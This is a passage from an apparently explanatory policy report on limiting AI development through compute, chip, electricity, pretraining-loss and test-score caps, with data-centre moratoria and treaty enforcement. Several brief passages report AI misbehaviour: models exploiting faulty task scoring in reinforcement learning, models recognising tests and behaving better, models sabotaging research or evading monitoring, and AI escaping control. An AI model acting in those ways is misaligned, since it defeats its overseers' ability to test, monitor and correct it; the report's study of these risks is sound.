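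Kyoto's penalty would fail badly in a compute agreement. If allowances grew 3.3 times a year, along with world AI computing capacity, a developer that exceeded its allowance by 100 units this year would lose 130 next year. Those 130 units would be the same share of the total as 39 units today, so the developer would come out well ahead. Kyoto's multiplier of 1.3 would have to rise to at least 3.3 to take back the same share of compute, and the developer would still keep its year's head start.

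A fine based on the price of compute would do little better. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. A fine of one and a half times that would be $210 million, about two days of Anthropic's recent spending on compute. The European fine works because cheating saves a polluter roughly the price of an allowance. But an AI developer that cheats may gain a lead over its competitors that could be worth billions, so the fine would have to reflect the value of that lead.

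### Trade measures and payments for AI

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans suggest two ways to pressure countries outside a compute agreement. Members could stop buying AI services from them or stop selling them AI chips. Refusing to buy services would hurt a country with a large AI export business, but not one that builds AI mainly for its own economy or armed forces. Refusing to sell chips would be more effective as long as members make nearly all the good ones.

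An ordinary tariff would probably be too weak to deter free-riders. If a country's exports to club members were worth 20% of its national income, a 5% tariff would cost it about 1% of that income, assuming its exporters absorbed the whole charge and sold as much as before. A government that expected AI to add more than that to its economy, or that feared for its security, would accept the tariff. In Nordhaus's results, the club also lost members as the restraint it demanded became more expensive.

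Payments look more promising for countries that have little chance of leading in AI but could host data centres for others. Members could offer them cheap access to advanced models, chips for running those models, or a share of the profits. This should be affordable because these countries would give up little. A close rival would want compensation for giving up its chance to lead, and no fund on the scale of the Montreal Protocol's could pay for that. Paying countries in chips could also undermine the limits, because chips sent for hospitals and schools could be used to train models.

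Companies could also escape a compute cap much faster than they can escape a carbon price. A steelmaker needs years to build a plant abroad, while an AI developer can rent a foreign data centre and send its code there in an afternoon, if the data centre has spare chips. A compute cap would therefore need rules for foreign cloud providers from the start, whereas Europe waited more than twenty years to charge its border levy.

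### Years to respond, or months

Climate agreements can be enforced slowly because greenhouse gases do their damage by accumulating. UNEP estimates that five years of global emissions at today's level raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. By that measure, Canada's excess emissions under Kyoto would add less than a thousandth of a degree. Other countries lost almost nothing by waiting for Canada's final report, and they could still have made it compensate for the excess later.

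A developer may be able to gain a lead in AI in less time than that. In the repeated game with two developers, a breach had to be discovered within six months, and in the game with six rivals, within one month. The scientists who traced the CFC-11 worked fast by the standards of environmental treaties, but they published their first evidence about five years after emissions had begun to rise. Kyoto and Paris also both require a year's notice to withdraw. Under a compute agreement with the same rule, a developer or country could use that year to stockpile chips and prepare its largest training run for the day the limit ended.

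## What a compute cap would count, and how efficiency gains erode it

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever year a factory emits it, so European regulators can go on counting tonnes. A fixed cap on FLOP, however, becomes looser as researchers find better training methods, because the same number of operations then produces a more capable model. Developers, legislators and campaigners have therefore also proposed limits on the number of chips a company holds, the share of its compute that goes to improving capabilities, pretraining loss, and scores on capability tests. Some of these limits would loosen less over time than a FLOP cap, but the quantities they restrict are harder to measure.

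### FLOP per training run

Engineers can work out how much computation a training run needs before it starts. Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Two of the six operations go to making the prediction and four to working out the adjustments. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use 450 billion parameters on each token and were trained on 27 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size would take 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

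People can still disagree about where a training run begins and ends. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both now continue training existing models instead of always starting from scratch. If each round counted separately, a company could stay under the limit indefinitely, so California's law adds later rounds, including reinforcement learning, to the original total. The count also depends on number format, since chips can multiply 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. By Nesov's figures, older chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. Two companies that ran identical Rubin chips for the same number of hours could therefore report totals that differ more than fourfold.

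Every FLOP figure now in law is a threshold, not a cap. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's recent disclosures. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Actual caps on FLOP appear only in treaty drafts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence, published one in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, around a twentieth of what outsiders think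 OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

| Law or proposal | FLOP | Threshold or cap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Threshold |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Threshold |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Threshold |
| Anthropic's recommendation | 10^25 | Threshold |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 | Threshold for monitoring |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | Cap |

### Chips held

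A limit on the number of chips a company holds avoids disputes over which computation counts as part of a training run, and it also caps the size of runs. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s can complete about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, however the company divides them. The limit also covers experiments and inference. People who want to slow all AI activity will see that as a strength, but customers would lose service as well as researchers losing computing power.

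The parties would need to agree how many H100s every other type of chip counts as, and the answer again depends on the number format. By Nesov's ratios, a Rubin chip counts as 2.2 times as many H100s when inspectors compare 8-bit speeds as when they compare 16-bit speeds. A country that owned mostly new chips would argue for using 16-bit speeds, so that its chips counted as fewer H100s. The naval powers had a similar dispute over how to weigh ships, and they settled it.

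### The share of compute that goes to research

A cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities requires a record of how every chip is used. Dean and Larsen would have each company log its workloads with the chip type, the hours, the user, and the code or model involved. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, sort the workloads into capabilities and everything else, and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their example of an unrestricted company, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and another 2% to customer conversations that the company then trains on. Another 19% only serves customers, and 7% is idle. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own allocation in its proposal for public measurements.

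Classifying how an AI company uses its compute is harder than recording how much it uses. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that counting all of a company's work as capabilities would be simple and hard to evade. They reject this definition because they want companies to spend the rest of their compute on safety and on outside customers. Their own definition counts doubtful cases as capabilities and pays little attention to work that uses little compute. It could therefore miss important work, since a small experiment sometimes leads to a very valuable discovery.

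A percentage cap also lets total compute grow. Suppose a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from two-thirds to 20%, while its stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's. After a year, 20% of the new stock equals 66% of the old stock, so the company uses about as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the cap. The cap has delayed growth in the company's research compute by about a year, but that growth then continues.

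On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that would make such a share a legal cap from April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The FLOP figure is used only to determine which developers the cap covers. The bill would also make these companies wait for a set period after a model's last update before using it to automate research.

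### Four options for slowing US companies

Becker's two mechanisms closely resemble ideas that the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, had published in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues ranked four options for the US government roughly from easiest to hardest to carry out.

The easiest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

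Training could then resume under the minimum shares of 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project is really about safety, because a company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would have to publish the results, giving them to its competitors. Meanwhile, the government would learn to measure capabilities itself and adjust the minimum shares according to what it found.

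The alternative to minimum shares is the nine-month wait before a model may do AI research, which doesn't limit compute. It keeps the newest model from helping to build its successor, which delays the point when a model would be able to sabotage the research or pass on its own aims. The group advises governments to choose one of the two measures, not both.

The group's ideal, the ceiling on risk, might be set at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company. That figure is only an example, and a high one, since it compounds to about 11% a year. A risk ceiling would give companies reason to agree on a safer algorithm even if it needed ten times as much compute, whereas a compute cap would discourage this because the algorithm would use up their allowance.

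### Pachocki's limit on loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, starts from the idea that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that later training mainly puts it to use. To measure prediction, a tester runs the model on text it has not seen and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, the loss of 0.904 that OpenAI reports for GPT-4o means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 40%. OpenAI's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.732, or 48%.

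Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects auditing to get harder as models become more aware that they are being tested. His example of a milestone that would let developers go past the first limit is a successor to monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Loss has practical advantages for setting such limits because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it can fall even when ordinary tests have become too easy to show improvement.

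The limit might bind very soon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). At the newer rate, the loss of OpenAI's internal model would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the older rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

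Companies would also have to measure loss in the same way. Suppose a model's total surprise over a passage is 150 units. If its software splits the passage into 200 tokens, the loss is 0.75 per token. If it splits the passage into 300, the loss is 0.5, although the predictions are equally good. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive per-token limit would make its models look much closer to it. Companies could fix this by dividing by characters instead of tokens and using a common test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could prepare such a text fairly easily.

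### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and giving three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone. The first was that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures reproduced by 机器之心 illustrate this well. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

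| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but permitted the much more capable o3. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Improvements in loss and in the index have sped up at different times. By Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of the curve, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that during that period, in April 2024, the best score on the public version of the index began to rise nearly twice as fast, at about the time that developers adopted reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In 2026 loss began to improve faster, but according to 机器之心,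 METR found no comparable acceleration in the index. Regulators who set a limit on loss would therefore not know what level of capability it allowed.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how training winds down, add a second objective, or prepare the data in a format that does not match the test. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't complain. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that has learned never to write the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but would have more trouble with a company that switches to predicting several tokens at a time, or drops next-token prediction altogether, for sound engineering reasons.

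The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more dangerous stage. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and if a task's scoring is faulty, heavy training teaches the model to exploit the fault. As evidence, Kaplan cited automated audits of four recent models, in which those with stronger pretraining behaved better. On a scale where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

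This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain its good behaviour. Kaplan concedes that the result is preliminary and that OpenAI has found a danger in models with lower loss, which can do more without writing out their reasoning. He thinks better models will also make better monitors. Nobody has yet shown which stage adds more risk, but either way the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is enough to rule out a limit on loss alone.

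Reinforcement learning does require a lot of compute, which would help a regulator. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the most a model can learn from one token in pretraining at about 16 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and get back only a pass or a fail, which is one bit at most. Those bits can be very useful, as o3 showed, but a company that used reinforcement learning to get around a limit on loss would need a great deal of compute. Capping research compute as well as loss would prevent much of this.

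Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research is automated and how closely people supervise it. Under this proposal, evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and the companies would wait some days before using each new model for capabilities research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise argues that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Larsen and colleagues prefer a cap on research compute, but would still welcome a limit on loss as it stands because they think it would slow development somewhat and companies could amend it later.

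### Scores on capability tests

A limit on test scores comes closest to what most people are worried about, but no single test stays useful long enough to base a limit on. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

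The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes. Each model has an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Because all the tests share one scale, statisticians can replace an easy test with a hard one without starting again, and they don't need results from every test for every model.

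The method still needs tests that the best models sometimes fail, and such tests are increasingly scarce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. A company also learns a model's score only after training it, by which time a forbidden model already exists and somebody could steal it or use it in secret. With FLOP, the company knows before training whether a run will exceed the limit.

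Kaplan argues that scores are harder to manipulate than loss, because a company that wants to look weaker must either sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. This is convincing for models on sale, but less so for unreleased models, which a company could make look weaker without hurting sales. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. For unreleased models, a limit on scores would depend almost entirely on the evaluators inside the company.

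### A cap that loosens sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a given level of capability needs only a sixth as much training compute as it did a year before. Analysts call a training run's compute, adjusted for these gains, its "effective compute". If progress continues at that rate, a run at a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP will, after two years, match a run of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP (6 × 6 × 10^26) with today's methods. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to a sixth of its level each year.

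| Years from now | What 10^26 FLOP is worth in today's terms | Cap that holds capability constant | H100s needed to reach that cap in about five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 560 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 90 |

The rate is uncertain. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was nearly threefold a year, which would make 10^26 FLOP worth about 8 × 10^26 after two years. Even so, no arms-control treaty has had to tighten its limits nearly that fast just to keep them equally strict. Negotiators could write a schedule of reductions into the agreement, but they would be guessing at discoveries nobody has made yet. The cap would loosen if they underestimated the gains, and it would forbid models that companies already sell if they overestimated them.

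Algorithmic gains would also weaken a freeze on chips. World AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so with a sixfold annual gain from algorithms, effective compute grows about twentyfold a year. A freeze would cut that to sixfold, removing about 40% of the growth as measured in orders of magnitude.

A cap that did fall on schedule would create a different danger, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. This is progress that researchers have made but are not allowed to use. If the cap had held capability constant for two years, a company that returned to a run of 10^26 FLOP would get 36 times the effective compute of its rivals' runs. The temptation to break the cap would grow every year that it worked, and a thief who stole the unused methods would gain as much. Other ways of slowing down also let an advantage build up. For example, a cap on the research share leaves a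 reserve of chips.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken much less. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also said a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no other limit on its research. If so, a cap at that level would slow the developer very little.

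Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and favour the richest ones. He put the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The disclosure put most of Anthropic's 2026 models at least ten times lower than that. McCandlish believes that a threshold of 10^26 by itself lets capable models through, and IT之家 reports that he blamed it for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He expects a 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks its training is more efficient.

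Low compute requirements are a bigger problem for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters. *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's design for such a treaty, would make companies publish their algorithmic discoveries. It treats publication as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the discoveries. backslashN points out that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may be soon. Another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects are easier than *Plan A* assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

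Nesov replies that Anthropic said "most" of its models, so the strongest may have used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since would cut this to about 10^26. By that estimate, a secret project to match Fable 5 would still need something like 20,000 H100s for five months, in a building that draws more than 25 megawatts, which inspectors could hope to find. If the sixfold trend continues, the same project would need only about 560 chips two years later.

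MIRI's draft treaty sets a far lower threshold and would require registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size completes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, 2 × 10^23 FLOP could do what 10^26 does today in about three and a half years. Even this very strict rule would therefore provide only a few years' delay unless something also slowed algorithmic progress.

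### Longer thinking in place of more training

A limit on training FLOP does not restrict the compute used to run a model, so a developer barred from training a larger model can use more compute on each answer from the permitted one. Reasoning models write out and check many steps before they answer, and their results improve as they use more compute. On many tests, a hundredfold increase in the compute used per question raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80%, though on others the gain levels off earlier.

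Cost limits who can use extra compute to get better answers. If a quick answer costs one cent, an answer with a hundred times the compute costs a dollar, which is too much for most chatbot conversations but very little for a question that would take an engineer a day. A company under a training cap would therefore save its most compute-intensive answers for its own research. It could also train its next model on the best of them, so that the new model needs less compute to reach them. A cap on total chips restricts this use of compute along with all others. Dean and Larsen's cap on the research share targets it more precisely, because it counts internal inference as capabilities compute when that inference serves capabilities research.

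### How much algorithmic progress depends on compute

The usual reply to the erosion argument is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. A cap on all research compute, unlike a cap on the final run, should therefore also slow the sixfold improvement. Even Kaplan, who plays down the size of single runs, calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 had gone to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of the models it released.

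Studies disagree about whether those experiments were necessary. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 improvements used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. Barnett, who favours strict limits, concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

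Counting improvements, however, gives small ones the same weight as large ones, and a method invented on a few chips may help only on many. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models. They could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, while the accepted figure for the period was 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from an older design to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, but Google's researchers had trained the original in 2017 on one machine with eight chips, in under four days.

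A compute cap would therefore probably not have prevented the invention of the transformer, but it would have held back much of the benefit. The same finding makes small secret clusters somewhat less worrying. If new methods bring the largest gains in the largest runs, a few hundred chips will take longer to catch up with today's frontier than the table above suggests.

The future effect of a compute cap depends most on whether AI researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two economic models to data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. In one, labour and compute were substitutes, so a company short of chips could make progress by using more research labour. The other took into account that experiments near the frontier grow along with it. In that model, labour and compute were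 complements, so extra labour was of little use without more compute. Since AI can now supply research labour in huge quantities, the two results lead to opposite forecasts. If labour can replace compute, a cap on research compute will soon become less effective; otherwise, it will restrain companies more as AI takes over the research. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to show which model is right.

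How fast a cap erodes would depend heavily on how much algorithmic progress slows when research compute is cut. Suppose a company cuts its research compute by 70%, from two-thirds of a fixed stock to 20%. If the rate of algorithmic progress falls in proportion, a sixfold yearly gain becomes about 1.7-fold, and after two years 10^26 FLOP is worth about 3 × 10^26 in today's terms, compared with 3.6 × 10^27 at the sixfold rate. If the rate falls only with the square root of compute, the yearly gain is about 2.7-fold, and 10^26 FLOP is worth about 7 × 10^26 after two years. If AI labour fully makes up for the lost compute, the cap erodes as fast as before.

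Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on the capabilities share, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They say this is most likely insufficient and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable. Growth in chips alone would give a similar figure. If a company's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, 15% of it will equal two-thirds of today's entire stock after about fifteen months. To make the slower pace last, regulators would have to cap the amount of research compute instead of the share.

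## What a limit on electricity would restrain

A government could also cap compute indirectly by limiting electricity. Every AI chip needs electricity, utilities already measure it, and in November 2026 American voters backed dozens of local restrictions on the data centres that use it. An electricity limit restricts how much computing a company can do with the chips it has. But it does little to stop any one training run, and it allows more computing whenever the company installs more efficient chips.

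### From watts to FLOP

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. The total energy it uses over time is measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws one megawatt (MW, a million watts) of power for an hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

An H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts (kW) at full load. Its share of the server, the network and the cooling brings the total to about 1.4 kW. Utilisation, the share of its top speed that the chip reaches in training, is again about 40%. The amount of computing that a supply of electricity will support is therefore

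FLOP = energy × top speed × utilisation ÷ power per chip.

For an H100, this comes to about 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, so the 70 million chip-hours of a 10^26 FLOP run use 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A company could complete the run in 90 days with about 32,000 chips drawing 45 MW. At a 1 GW site, it could finish in four days if 700,000 chips could work together as efficiently as the 32,000.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips carry out about 2.25 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100, from the previous generation. Each needs 1.8 to 2.3 kW with everything included, according to *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击*, an analysis of American restrictions on building data centres by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (2026). The table assumes 2 kW per chip and the same 40% utilisation.

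| A run of 10^26 FLOP | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 70 million | 31 million |
| Electricity | 98 GWh | 62 GWh |
| Steady power over 90 days | 45 MW | 29 MW |
| Time at a 1 GW site | 4 days | 2.6 days |

The newer chip does the same run with over a third less electricity. Using 8-bit numbers where possible would save more, and so would reducing the power used for cooling and other overheads. A site that cut these overheads from 0.3 kW to 0.1 kW for every kilowatt reaching its servers would get 18% more computing from the same supply.

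The gains can be much larger for inference. GeekPark reports that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell system when the cloud company CoreWeave ran the same model on both. Most customers won't get Rubin until 2027. After that, a company with a fixed power supply could run many more AI agents, including agents that do AI research.

Regulators would also have to specify whether a cap applies to a site's rated capacity or to the power it actually draws, as measured by a meter. By GeekPark's figures, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has about 270,000 Blackwell chips per gigawatt, or 3.7 kW per chip, but a site's rated capacity can include a reserve that its chips never draw. A cap on rated capacity would therefore allow less computing than an equal cap on metered power.

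### Power caps and energy caps

A company limited to 45 MW can still complete four training runs of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips in a year, or one run four times as large. The cap limits how many chips the company can run at once, but the company decides how to use them.

A cap on annual energy use leaves more room for a sudden breakout than a cap on power. An allowance of 400 GWh a year is equivalent to drawing about 46 MW around the clock, but a company could build a 1 GW site, leave it idle, and then use the whole allowance in about 17 days. A power cap would prevent that, so it is better suited to limiting AI, although annual energy matters more for emissions.

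Neither kind of cap would stop a single large run if it applied to a whole country. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), a campaign group's argument for a moratorium, cites a projection that American data centres could use 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 12% of national demand. That is enough for about 5,900 runs of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips. A cap at a tenth of that would still leave enough electricity for about 590 runs a year.

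The size of individual sites may matter more later. Frontier training runs already draw more than 100 MW, and GeekPark reports that Epoch AI's trend implies 4 to 16 GW for the largest run in 2030. The largest known AI campus, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has just over 1 GW. If nobody could build larger sites, developers would have to spread their biggest runs over several. Google has already trained its Gemini models at more than one location. Its DiLoCo method allows training across distant data centres, but the method's developers acknowledge that it can only supplement very large clusters for now.

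### Moratoria and ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town sided with the industry. Rike and Buchanan's *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (2026) reports that at least 17 of the measures were outright bans on large data centres and that 11 Ohio towns passed total or near-total bans.

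States control far more land and power than towns do. Greg Abbott, the outgoing governor of Texas, froze grid connections and air permits for data centres in August, pending an audit. Gina Hinojosa, who will succeed him, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The next governor of Georgia plans to halt new construction by executive order. GeekPark reports that states whose incoming governors have promised some kind of pause account for about 41% of planned American capacity. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centres above 20 MW in 2026, but the governor vetoed it (Singh, *The Two-Front Squeeze*).

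The 20 MW threshold would have been a weak limit on AI. A site just below it could power about 10,000 Blackwell chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months.

Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which has little chance of passing, uses a broader definition. It would cover any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its size, as well as sites above 20 MW with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Owners could not build new sites or upgrade existing ones until Congress had passed laws on product safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment, and had expressly ended the moratorium. The Department of Energy could inspect sites and demand records. The ban on upgrades matters most for limiting AI, because it would stop companies from installing more efficient chips to get more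 computing power from the same electricity supply.

Another proposal is the "Limits to AI Act" from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, a group that opposes continual economic growth. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents the act as a way to put lasting bounds on AI's threats to people and nature. The threats it cites include AI escaping human control and harms that data centres already cause, such as air and noise pollution and heavy use of energy and water. The article notes that the largest data centre of 2010 could draw 0.1 GW and that Nvidia is now planning one a hundred times larger. A 10 GW site full of H100s could draw enough energy in ten hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

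### Singapore and Ireland

Other countries restricted data centres before the AI boom, and their rules did not last. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used around 7% of its electricity. It lifted the pause in 2022, then awarded about 80 MW of capacity to four applicants chosen partly for their efficiency. In 2024 it announced at least 300 MW more. Meanwhile, builders moved across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data-centre markets.

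Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin in the early 2020s. Data centres' share of the country's electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies kept filling sites that already had connections. In December 2025 the regulator reopened the grid to new data centres, on condition that they provide generation or storage to match their demand and meet most of that demand with renewable power.

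Both governments were trying to protect a small grid, so they had reason to relent once builders offered cleaner or more flexible power. A government trying to limit AI capabilities would not have that reason.

### How far a freeze would slow AI

The local bans have had little effect so far. More than 300 of them have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to come online in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). GeekPark cites a count of at least 21 large projects cancelled between July and early November, nearly as many as in all of 2025, so opposition may be having more effect than the delays suggest. Even so, US data center capacity should nearly double by 2028, or almost triple if the sites at risk of delay go ahead (Morales, 2026, *US data center capacity set to nearly double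 by 2028 despite bans*).

GeekPark also considers a much harsher case, in which the United States builds none of the projects that are still only planned. It assumes that companies finish everything already under construction, that chips remain available, and that no construction moves abroad. American data centres of all kinds have about 60 GW of capacity today, and another 57 to 90 GW is under construction. Capacity would therefore stop growing at roughly 120 to 150 GW in about 2028. That is at least as much as Morales forecasts for that year, so even a complete freeze on new projects would make little difference before then.

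After 2028, growth would have to come from better chips and algorithms. GeekPark starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, and assumes that chips alone would provide a twofold gain. The table shows its results for two rates of algorithmic progress, with the sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* added between them.

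| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute without a freeze | With a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12- to 15-fold | 6-fold |
| 6-fold | 24- to 30-fold | 12-fold |
| 10-fold | 40- to 50-fold | 20-fold |

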